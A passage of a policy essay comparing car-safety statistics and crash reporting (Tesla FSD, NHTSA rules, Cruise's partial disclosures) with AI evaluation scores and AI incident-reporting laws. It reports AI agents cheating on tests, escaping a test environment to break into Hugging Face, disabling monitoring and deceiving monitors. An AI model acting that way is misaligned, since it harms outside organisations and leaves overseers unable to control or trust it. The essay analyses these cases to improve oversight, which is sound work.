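The new report did let readers choose a better comparison group. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman used Tesla's figures to compare FSD with manually driven Teslas that had automatic braking and similar features switched on. On highways, FSD's advantage was 5.9 times over the average American car and 1.8 times over those Teslas. The second comparison is much more useful to an owner deciding whether to switch FSD on. Tesla's later figures have the same gap. Electrek reported that Tesla claimed one major collision per 5.3 million miles on FSD and one per 660,000 for the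 average driver, a ratio of eight. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gave one per 2.2 million miles for manually driven Teslas with the safety features, which would reduce the ratio to about 2.4.

Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts even the 1.8 figure. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla says five seconds gives a driver enough time to notice a hazard and take over, but Koopman replies that surprised drivers can take much longer. He also knows of fatal crashes in which the car was too badly damaged to send Tesla any data, so the worst crashes may be missing. Tesla says it publishes no separate figure for deaths because the car's automatic reports do not record them. Koopman concludes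 that nobody can tell from this report whether FSD makes driving safer or more dangerous.

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but it has given European regulators a more careful analysis than the one behind its advertising. In its *Article 39* dashboard, which supports its application for approval across the European Union, Tesla compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have the safety features, one type of road at a time. It reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD in North America. It acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic or time of day, and that drivers may choose to use FSD when conditions are easier.

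Road type alone can change the result considerably. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reported 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometres of FSD driving by European customers, against 627 in 1,295.7 million kilometres of manual driving. Tesla divided one rate by the other and claimed 4.1 times fewer crashes. But customers did 64% of their FSD driving on highways, where crashes are rarer, and 45% of their manual driving. If FSD had kept its crash rate on each type of road but covered the same mix of roads as manual driving, the advantage would have been about 3.1 times.

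Twelve collisions is also a very small sample. A standard calculation that accounts only for chance gives a range of roughly 2.4 to 8 times for the true advantage, before any correction for the roads. In July, Tesla's figure for Europe had been 5.2.

Even a corrected average would combine many software updates. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that each update improved some driving behaviours and worsened others, and that the distance between driver interventions rose and fell "like the stock market". Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla withholds the software version from virtually all its federal crash reports, so outsiders cannot easily sort the crashes by version.

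The contrast between the advertising and the European dashboard suggests that Tesla publishes better comparisons when it needs a regulator's approval. That approval was still undecided at the start of December. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026), member states might vote on December 15 on the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving.

No American agency has taken responsibility for checking the advertised figures. NHTSA referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising and has brought no case against Tesla over the figures. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect the data and methods behind any public claim about safety (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

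### Seventeen crashes and no miles

The senators also asked for mileage. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, but its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page says they need not report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* could give the number of crashes Tesla had reported by early 2026, but no mileage to compare it with.

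Suppose a robotaxi company has reported 17 crashes. The mileages below are illustrative and do not describe any real fleet.

| Illustrative miles driven | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 34 | about 29,400 |
| 1 million | 17 | about 58,800 |
| 2 million | 8.5 | about 117,600 |

If human drivers on the same streets had 12 comparable crashes per million miles (another invented figure), the fleet's crash rate would be nearly three times theirs at half a million miles and lower than theirs at two million. Without the mileage, nobody can calculate the fleet's rate or tell which comparison is correct.

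When a company withholds its exposure, other people estimate it. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, put the robotaxis' record at four times worse than human driving. Critics' comparisons need the same caution as Tesla's. Robotaxi companies must report some minor collisions that a human driver would never mention to the police, so comparing their reports with police records can make a robotaxi look more dangerous than it is, just as the comparison with towed vehicles made FSD look safer than it is.

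### California's disengagement reports

California did collect mileage, but its figures still misled people. For about a decade, its Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing automated cars to report their miles and "disengagements" each year. A disengagement meant that the technology had failed or that the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

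But a test driver may take over because the shift is ending, there are roadworks ahead, or the driver is nervous. Each company decided for itself which takeovers had been necessary for safety. In its first report, in December 2015, Google explained that its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It reported 341 disengagements over 424,331 miles, and drivers took over for safety in 69 of them. Google replayed those 69 in simulation and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13.

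The same driving therefore gives one event every 1,244, 6,150 or 32,641 miles. Google's use of simulation was sensible, since a needless takeover is weak evidence about the software. It also meant that Google judged its own car with its own simulator. A company with a stricter definition of a necessary takeover could rise in the rankings without improving its driving.

The 2019 reports made the problem obvious. The Chinese company Baidu reported 18,050 miles per disengagement, more than Waymo's 13,219. Yet Baidu had reported only 206 a year earlier and had driven less than a tenth as far as Waymo in the state. Tesla barely appeared in the reports because it classed the system it was developing on customers' cars as Level 2, which the requirement did not cover. Waymo and Cruise publicly criticised the measure in early 2020. A company could improve its score by testing on quiet roads or, more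 dangerously, by discouraging its drivers from taking over.

In April 2025, the department published draft rules that replaced the disengagement count with reports of hard braking, stuck vehicles and system failures that affect driving. A car can log hard braking without anyone judging whether it was necessary. The new categories also suit cars with no test driver on board. Bauranov would still have NHTSA collect reports of unplanned disengagements and takeovers by remote staff nationally, because they can reveal a hazard before it causes a crash. The reports are useful for that purpose, as long as nobody uses the totals to rank companies.

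### One AI model, several true scores

AI developers and evaluators face the same choices when they score a model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

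A model cheats when it exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The estimate is lowest if the evaluator counts cheated runs as failures, highest if it counts them as successes, and in between if it discards them. Here the choice changed the result by a factor of about 25. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and it had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

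Different readers need different scoring rules. A business that wants working software should count cheating as failure. Someone assessing whether a model could break out of its test environment should be alarmed by the cheating itself, because finding and exploiting a flaw takes skill. METR published all three figures and explained why they differ, but a developer could quote just one of them without saying anything false.

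The software used to run a test can affect results as much as the scoring method. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. In September 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize got the lower score with its standard "harness", the software that presents the puzzles to a model and passes back its answers, and the higher score with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model during a long task.

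ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other companies' models, because all of the models can use the standard harness. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true only of the higher score. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for citing that score, since customers will use the model with the company's own tools. The higher score may even be more relevant to a safety assessment, because a capable attacker would also build the best tools available.

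A carmaker always benefits from a low crash rate, but an AI developer may want to show customers a high score in programming and regulators a low one in hacking. The two tests draw on many of the same skills, so if the developer used its best harness for programming and a basic one for hacking, both scores could be accurate but the contrast between them would be misleading.

The number of attempts has a similar effect. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a dangerous task has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A developer could report either figure. The 5% would reassure people much more, but the 64% is more relevant to the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly.

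### What system cards omit, and when they appear

Developers could explain these choices in their system cards, but they have published some cards late and released some models without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card in August, about six weeks after the release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model.

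Each company had an explanation, but a card published after release cannot help anyone decide whether to rely on the model in the meantime. SB 53 now requires frontier developers to publish their transparency reports by the time of release, but it does not require them to report the harness, the number of attempts or how they scored cheating, which readers need to interpret the scores.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure more broadly by scoring companies on what they reveal about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed the criteria and the list of companies between editions, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. They found companies most secretive about training data, computing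 power and what happens once people use a model. The last of these includes exposure, meaning how much people use the model. If a developer discloses that it blocked 500 attempts to get help with a cyberattack, readers need to know whether that was out of a million conversations or a billion.

Software agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have even less documentation. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by another group of university researchers, examined 30 of them and found that for 25, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests. Only four had a system card written for the agent itself. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because the surrounding software can substantially change what a model does, as the ARC Prize scores show.

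### Fixing the measures in advance

These cases support a disclosure rule under which a company names its safety metrics before the test or reporting period begins. Each result should come with the exposure, the exact software or model version and the test conditions. Under this rule, Tesla would have had to say in advance whether it was counting crashes in which airbags deployed or crashes in which a vehicle was towed, and to report its miles by type of road. An AI developer would have to state the harness, the number of attempts, the safeguards in place and how it treated cheating.

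Companies may object that exposure data is commercially sensitive. Mileage by city reveals where a robotaxi business is growing, and an AI developer's usage figures would interest its competitors. Waymo publishes its mileage anyway, which suggests that the harm is tolerable. But Waymo has less to lose than a small competitor, because it provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides and its numbers are favorable. A regulator could let smaller companies publish some figures after a delay, as long as they published the safety claim and the exposure data at the same time.

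A more serious objection to fixed measures is that once companies know which number counts, they can improve it without improving safety. California's disengagement reports made this possible. AI developers can also train a model on problems that resemble a known test, and models now look for flaws in the scoring. A measure kept unchanged for ten years would probably be worthless by the end.

A company that fixes a measure in advance could still replace it if it stopped working, as long as the company gave its reasons and published the old and new results side by side for a time. Waymo's release notes come close to this. Evaluators could also announce the scoring rules while keeping the test questions secret, so that developers knew how they would be judged but could not prepare answers.

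Some measures are also harder to game than others. The surest way for a robotaxi company to lower its injury rate is to injure fewer people, and hospitals, police and insurers would notice many of the injuries it tried to hide. Frontier developers cannot wait for catastrophes to happen and count them, so they have to rely on proxy tests. Those tests will need replacing more often than a crash rate does, and developers should not decide alone when to replace them.

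## Incident reporting: what must be reported, and what slips through

A mandatory reporting rule limits a company's choice over which events outsiders hear about, because the company must tell the authorities about any crash or security failure that meets the rule's definition. Serious events can still go unreported if the definition is badly written. NHTSA has collected crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021 and has amended its rule three times. The AI laws are much newer, and their definitions had their first serious test in July 2026, when software agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

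### How the Standing General Order works

Before 2021, NHTSA learned about many crashes too late to investigate them properly. Its older early-warning rules require quarterly reports of some deaths and injuries, mostly after somebody has alleged a defect, and the reports do not show whether the vehicle had an automated system. Since 2021, the Standing General Order has required reports of individual crashes. It binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026 and include carmakers, software developers and fleet operators. It covers crashes on public roads involving prototypes as well as vehicles on sale.

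A crash is reportable only if the automated system was on at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it began. NHTSA defended this window in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) as allowing for the time it takes to hand over control and for drivers who are unsure whether they or the car are driving. Without the window, a crash would not have to be reported if the system switched off just before impact.

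NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can count as "involved" without touching anything if someone alleges that its steering or braking contributed to a collision between others. Waymo leaves these crashes out of its published rates but must report them to NHTSA if they meet one of the triggers below.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance | Deadline |
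|---|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a vulnerable road user struck | Report | Report | Five days after notice |
| A vehicle towed away | Report | No report | Five days after notice |
| Lesser property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something | Report | No report | 15th of the following month |

A "vulnerable road user" is anyone not riding in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. This includes motorcyclists and people in wheelchairs as well as pedestrians and cyclists. The rules are stricter for an automated driving system (ADS) because it does the whole driving task.

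The deadline starts when the company receives "notice", which can be a signal from the car, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper article. The company must report even if it disputes the facts or has not verified them. NHTSA prefers an early report that may be wrong to a verified one that arrives after the evidence is gone.

On the form, companies report the vehicle, the type of road, what the vehicle hit, how it was moving before the crash, the damage, the worst injury alleged, and whether the system was operating in the conditions its maker designed it for. They also provide a written account of the crash, but they can ask NHTSA to withhold it from the public.

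### What the third amendment removed

Before the third amendment took effect on June 16, 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and ten days to update the report. They now have five days to report such a crash, and need to update the report only when they learn something materially new about certain fields.

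NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) makes a persuasive case against the one-day reporting deadline. The deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Most companies called or wrote to the agency about notable crashes anyway.

NHTSA also stopped asking several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information. Its staff had sometimes mistaken duplicate reports for separate crashes. The agency removed questions it considered unimportant to safety and no longer required a monthly report from companies with nothing to report. Those monthly reports had been useful because they made each company state that it knew of no reportable crash. Now, a company that files nothing may have had no crash to report, or may have failed to report one.

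The narrower reporting triggers were a greater loss. Level 2 crashes no longer have to be reported if the only trigger was a towed vehicle. Companies previously reported every ADS crash, however slight. The new conditions mainly exclude crashes in which another driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA accepts that an automated car can contribute to a crash while stationary, for instance by stopping in a bad place, but it found reports of minor bumps less useful than other reports.

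NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on crash reports, down 39% from 31,319. It puts the cost at about $2.4 million across some 110 companies, or $22,000 each. The motor industry's main trade group and the Texas transportation department were among the commenters who questioned the estimates. Even if the cost were several times higher, it would be a minor expense for a carmaker.

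### What NHTSA learned from the reports

NHTSA uses the reports to look for patterns that a single crash would not reveal. In October 2024, for example, it opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after finding reports of four crashes that local police would have had little reason to connect. In all four, Full Self-Driving was on and sun glare, fog or dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

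Minor crashes can matter too. In May 2024 the agency began investigating Waymo cars that had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, and a year later Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars. Nobody had been hurt, but a car that doesn't recognise a chain across a driveway has a fault worth correcting before it hurts someone. The third amendment still requires companies to report such collisions because the automated car did the striking.

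NHTSA says that the Level 2 reports alone have informed "numerous" investigations. It does not say how many of those led to recalls, or how many it would have opened anyway because of complaints and press coverage. The order has clearly helped NHTSA spot possible defects, but it is harder to tell how much it has improved safety.

### What the reports miss

In 2026 NHTSA refused to make companies include their mileage in the reports, because the order is not meant for comparing companies and the agency can request the figure during an investigation. It also refused to require reports of near misses, because reporting them would increase the burden on companies.

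The entries need careful reading because some companies labelled Level 2 systems as ADS and vice versa, an error NHTSA was working with them to correct in 2025. A crash can still appear more than once if two companies report it and the details do not match well enough for NHTSA to link the reports.

A more serious distortion arises because some cars send their makers much more data than others. A robotaxi operator usually knows at once that one of its cars has crashed. A maker of privately owned Level 2 cars may not learn of a crash until the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. A company with good data can therefore report more crashes than a careless rival that receives no data from its cars. Even Tesla, which collects a great deal of data, misses crashes. When NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation in 2024, it found that Tesla received data mostly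 from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that American police record.

*CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, from the product-testing non-profit Consumer Reports, gives two examples from Ford. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another fatal crash, in Philadelphia, when NTSB investigators contacted it after a month. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not designed the collection to detect crashes.

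Consumer Reports supported renewing the order but proposed requiring any company that can monitor its vehicles remotely to look for reportable crashes. This would remove a bad incentive, since a company can now shorten its crash list by not looking, and one that invests in detection looks worse. But it might also discourage companies from building remote monitoring, or push them to collect more data about drivers. NHTSA could limit both effects by applying the requirement only to data a company already collects, and this narrower version would still have covered Ford.

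NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that it already covers information from any source. That does not answer Consumer Reports' complaint, which was about information a company could obtain but does not seek.

The agency had to consult the public because in March 2023 the White House's Office of Management and Budget had approved collection of the reports for three years. It received 14 comments, four of them from one man. Most supported extending the approval for another three years and asked for changes, including independent verification of the reports. NHTSA rejected the changes and in May 2026 asked for approval of the order unchanged. It argued that verification would delay the reports, and that it already checks them against police records, complaints and news coverage. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation, and has invited more evidence on the 30-second window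 to inform that regulation.

### How the AI laws define an incident

Every event on NHTSA's list involves an impact that has already happened, but many are minor. In most cases, the American AI laws also require reports only after harm has occurred, but the harm must be far more serious.

| Law | What must be reported | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Theft of, or tampering with, model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
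| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, both from January 2027 | "Critical safety incidents", a similar short list | 72 hours in New York |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
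| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* lists California's two deadlines. The European deadlines are stricter for the events most likely to need a quick response. They also apply when a developer has only a reasonably likely suspicion that its model was the cause. The developer must then send further reports until it has resolved the incident.

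The definitions treat theft of model weights very differently. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and nobody had yet been hurt. If the developer had signed the Code, it would have five days to tell the European Commission. California's weights clause would not require a report, because the definition quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) covers only theft that results in harm. A report made after that harm would be much less useful as an early warning.

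California's deadline also starts at "discovery", which creates the same problem as NHTSA's "notice", because a developer that barely monitors its agents will discover fewer incidents.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents were seeking secret information that would help them cheat on the test, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. METR later examined the agents' behavior.

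California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Act's wording largely supports them.

The clause on model weights does not fit, because it requires a death or injury and nobody has reported either. It is also aimed at people or software gaining access to a frontier model's weights, whereas these agents intruded on another company.

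The clause on catastrophic risk comes close to covering the incident. Under SB 53, the conduct that can create such a risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and, in the words of a California State Assembly analysis, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The agents did both. But the clause applies only once a catastrophic risk has resulted in harm, and the known harm to Hugging Face was far below the scale in the Act's definition.

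Loss of control is the most natural description of the incident, because OpenAI had put the agents in a closed environment and they attacked a company outside it. But the loss-of-control clause also requires a death or injury, so the agents' behaviour alone could not make the incident reportable.

The remaining clause, on deception, is the only one that requires no actual harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not apply if the developer designed a test to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI was testing what its models could do, but it had not designed the test to make them leave the test environment, so the exception probably would not apply. Advocates of reporting could argue that agents able to escape and attack a company on their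 own show a greater risk of catastrophe by definition. OpenAI could reply that breaking out of a test environment is not the same as deceiving the developer, and that the incident revealed a weakness in its testing but did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

Both readings are reasonable, which is a weakness of the clause. A developer has to decide within days of an embarrassing failure whether its own model has become materially more dangerous.

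An equivalent event on the road would be much easier to classify. If an experimental driverless car left its test track, turned onto a public street and scraped a parked car, its operator would have to report the crash by the middle of the following month, even if nobody was hurt. No engineer would have to estimate the chance of a future disaster.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the intrusion, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 18, 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The intrusion fits the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, regardless of casualties. It is less clear whether European law required the notice, since the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market and one of these models had not been released. OpenAI may have preferred to report when in doubt, which is easier under a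 rule that explicitly mentions cyberattacks.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and sued it on November 16, alleging public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Neither claim depends on SB 53's reporting duty. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quoted an allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", wording close to SB 53's deception clause. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports.

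A report under SB 53 would have added little in this case, because the public knew the outline by July 21. The law matters more when no victim notices and speaks up. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the intrusion "one of 80 known incidents". His office said it could not tell how large the problem was because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

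### OpenAI asks for a wider law

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It proposed requiring developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. The company's definition of such incidents, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, covers behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal security.

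The definition is better than SB 53's because it describes something a model does, without requiring a death, and because "could" would include some attempts that fail. Compulsory monitoring would also address the problem of discovering incidents, much as Consumer Reports' proposal would for crashes. But developers would still need a clear obligation to report the incidents they find to the state.

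The Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable under SB 53 because it did not meet the Act's harm thresholds. Extending the Act to models in training would not have changed that, because its definition of catastrophic risk already covers risks from developing a model as well as from releasing it. Legislators would have to change the thresholds to make such an incident reportable.

OpenAI's definition would also miss incidents that stay inside the developer. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That is alarming even if no outside organisation loses data. SB 53's deception clause might cover this behaviour, but only if OpenAI concluded that it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

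The legislature had ten days left in its session when OpenAI made its request, and no amendment to the incident definition had become public by early December. On November 18 the state published broad recommendations for AI safety legislation, which legislators would still have to turn into law. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes them as including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies.

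The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the companies to negotiate a voluntary safety pact with independent verification, saying that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have adopted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model did something on its own that no user had requested and that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the intrusion, but it also left the developer to judge the risk.

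### The case for reporting near misses

The most direct remedy is to report near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so. By this definition, the Hugging Face intrusion harmed Hugging Face and was a near miss for everyone else, since the agents might have chosen another target, such as a hospital.

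Near misses are valuable because the same failure can cause serious harm on one occasion and none on another. If an AI agent escapes its test environment and does nothing harmful, the escape still shows that the barrier is weak. Serious accidents are also too rare to teach a regulator much on their own. Aviation has relied on this reasoning since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and air traffic controllers. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. Accidents and crimes do not qualify for this protection.

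Kara's brief for GovAI would extend mandatory AI reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. Without protection, a company that reports a near miss may be creating evidence for a later lawsuit against it. But if a developer could avoid all liability by filing a report, it would have less reason to prevent the incident. Aviation's exclusions for accidents and crimes are a sensible starting point for limiting this protection, and a legislature could also withhold it from a developer that lets the same failure happen again.

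The brief also covers what happens after a report. Kara wants rules on which data developers must preserve, independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases, and a plan to fix each failure, with follow-up checks. He also wants developers to share the lessons across the industry, which neither OpenAI's notice to the EU nor its voluntary reports guaranteed.

His proposal for more reliable attribution of agents has no real equivalent in driving, because cars already have number plates and vehicle identification numbers. Hugging Face could tell that someone had broken in before the public knew whose agents were responsible. If the victim of an attack cannot identify the developer, and the developer has not noticed what its agents did, neither can file a complete report.

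### Which triggers would work for AI?

NHTSA kept its definition of a crash broad and objective so that companies would have to make fewer judgement calls. A mechanic can see that an airbag has fired, a hospital has a record of the patient, and a towing company has an invoice, so a carmaker that fails to report a crash may later be found out.

A "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves no such trace. Experts with full access to a model could disagree about how much the risk has increased, and the developer has a financial reason to choose the lower estimate. It may do so honestly, because the engineers who built a safeguard are likely to see its failure as a fixable bug. They may well be right, but the state still needs to know that the safeguard failed.

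AI laws could use observable triggers too. A developer could have to report whenever:

- an agent gains access to a computer system that nobody authorised it to use;
- model weights leave the systems approved to store them;
- a model switches off or evades its monitoring outside a test of that behaviour;
- the developer stops a training run or withdraws a model because of something the model did.

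All of these triggers except the last would normally leave records in computer logs. The last would need an exception for routine technical faults, or developers would hesitate to stop a run when they should. Developers hold most of the logs, so outsiders would find these triggers harder to check than whether an airbag deployed. Even so, developers could report what happened without having to estimate the probability of disaster.

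The main objection to such a list is that it would produce more reports than a small agency could read. California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the office needs access to specialist expertise and has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. Many trivial reports could hide a serious one. NHTSA's experience partly supports this worry, because it raised its reporting thresholds after finding that reports of minor bumps rarely helped its investigators.

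But NHTSA's workload shows that a large number of reports can be manageable. The agency expects about 9,600 a year, including updates, and estimates that three-quarters of them take 15 minutes each to review. Reviewing those takes roughly 1,800 hours, less than a full year's work for one analyst, although the remaining quarter take longer.

AI incidents would each take far longer to assess, but there are far fewer developers. If ten developers each filed 80 reports a year and each report took a specialist a full working day to assess, three or four specialists could do the work. These numbers are only illustrative, and a loose definition of a reportable incident could multiply them. Safeguards may block agents' attempts at forbidden actions thousands of times a day. If each blocked attempt had to be reported as a near miss, there would be too many reports to read.

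Sorting incidents by severity, as NHTSA does with crashes, could limit the volume of reports. Developers could report breaches of an outside system within days and failures contained within the company once a month. For blocked attempts, they could send only totals, along with the number of hours the agents had run. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries, discusses combining mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels. A voluntary channel would suit events that fit no category but worry the people who saw them.

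NHTSA first collected reports of every ADS crash, then narrowed the rule after four years, when it could tell which reports had been useful. California started with a narrow list, so its emergency office will have little evidence about which other AI incidents are worth adding. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, and the first one could leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

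## False, incomplete and late reports

A company can recognise that it has to report an event and still leave out the most important fact, as Cruise did in October 2023. Many of Cruise's internal messages later became public, so outsiders can follow how the omission happened almost hour by hour.

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour. Cruise later explained that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so the car moved out of traffic when it should have made an emergency stop.

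Early news coverage blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's managers had a video that proved otherwise, and they spent the night trying to correct the story. They were right about the first collision, but most of them did not yet know about the dragging.

### What Cruise told each agency

The fullest account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to examine Cruise's dealings with officials. Cruise filed the firm's report (Cruise, 2024) with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

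At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, an engineer wrote in an internal chat that the car had driven on with the woman underneath. A 45-second video showing the dragging was posted in the same chat at 6:28 a.m. The dragging was discussed at two leadership meetings, at 6:00 and 6:45 a.m., with a combined attendance of 109. Cruise began its first briefing for officials at 10:05 a.m., and notes from a preparatory meeting that morning described the dragging as "the biggest issue".

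The staff who gave the briefings planned to play the video and wait for questions.

| Agency | What happened on October 3 | When it got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video call at 10:30 a.m.; the playback stopped before the dragging, and nobody at Cruise mentioned it | 1:40 p.m. the same day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Meeting at 11:30 a.m.; most of the Cruise staff who remembered said the full video played, with glitches, but the DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped | October 13 |
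| CPUC | Phone call at about 12:30 p.m. that left out the dragging; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the video | October 19 |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire agencies | Meeting at 3:30 p.m.; the full video played without trouble | Watched it at the meeting |

The city officials noticed the second movement at once. They had Cruise replay the video as many as half a dozen times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. Two Cruise employees in the room had never seen the full video, and one described the moment the car moved again as a "jolt of lightning". The second movement was clear to anyone who saw the whole video, so Cruise should have realized from the other agencies' silence that they had not seen it.

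Some people at Cruise did realise this. Quinn Emanuel's report found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had missed the dragging. A forensic search of the presenter's computer could not establish which video the department had watched. When the DMV asked for a nine-camera recording on October 10, Cruise showed it a different edit that left out the camera angles with the clearest view of the dragging. It uploaded the full video only after officials objected.

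Cruise gave journalists less, showing them a clip that ended just before its own car hit the woman. It kept showing the clip well into the afternoon of October 3.

### The written reports to NHTSA

At the time, Cruise had to send NHTSA a written report within a day and an update on the tenth day. On the form, NHTSA asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging wrote the first draft and sent it to three colleagues for approval. Two of them were lawyers who knew that the car had moved again. The edits changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

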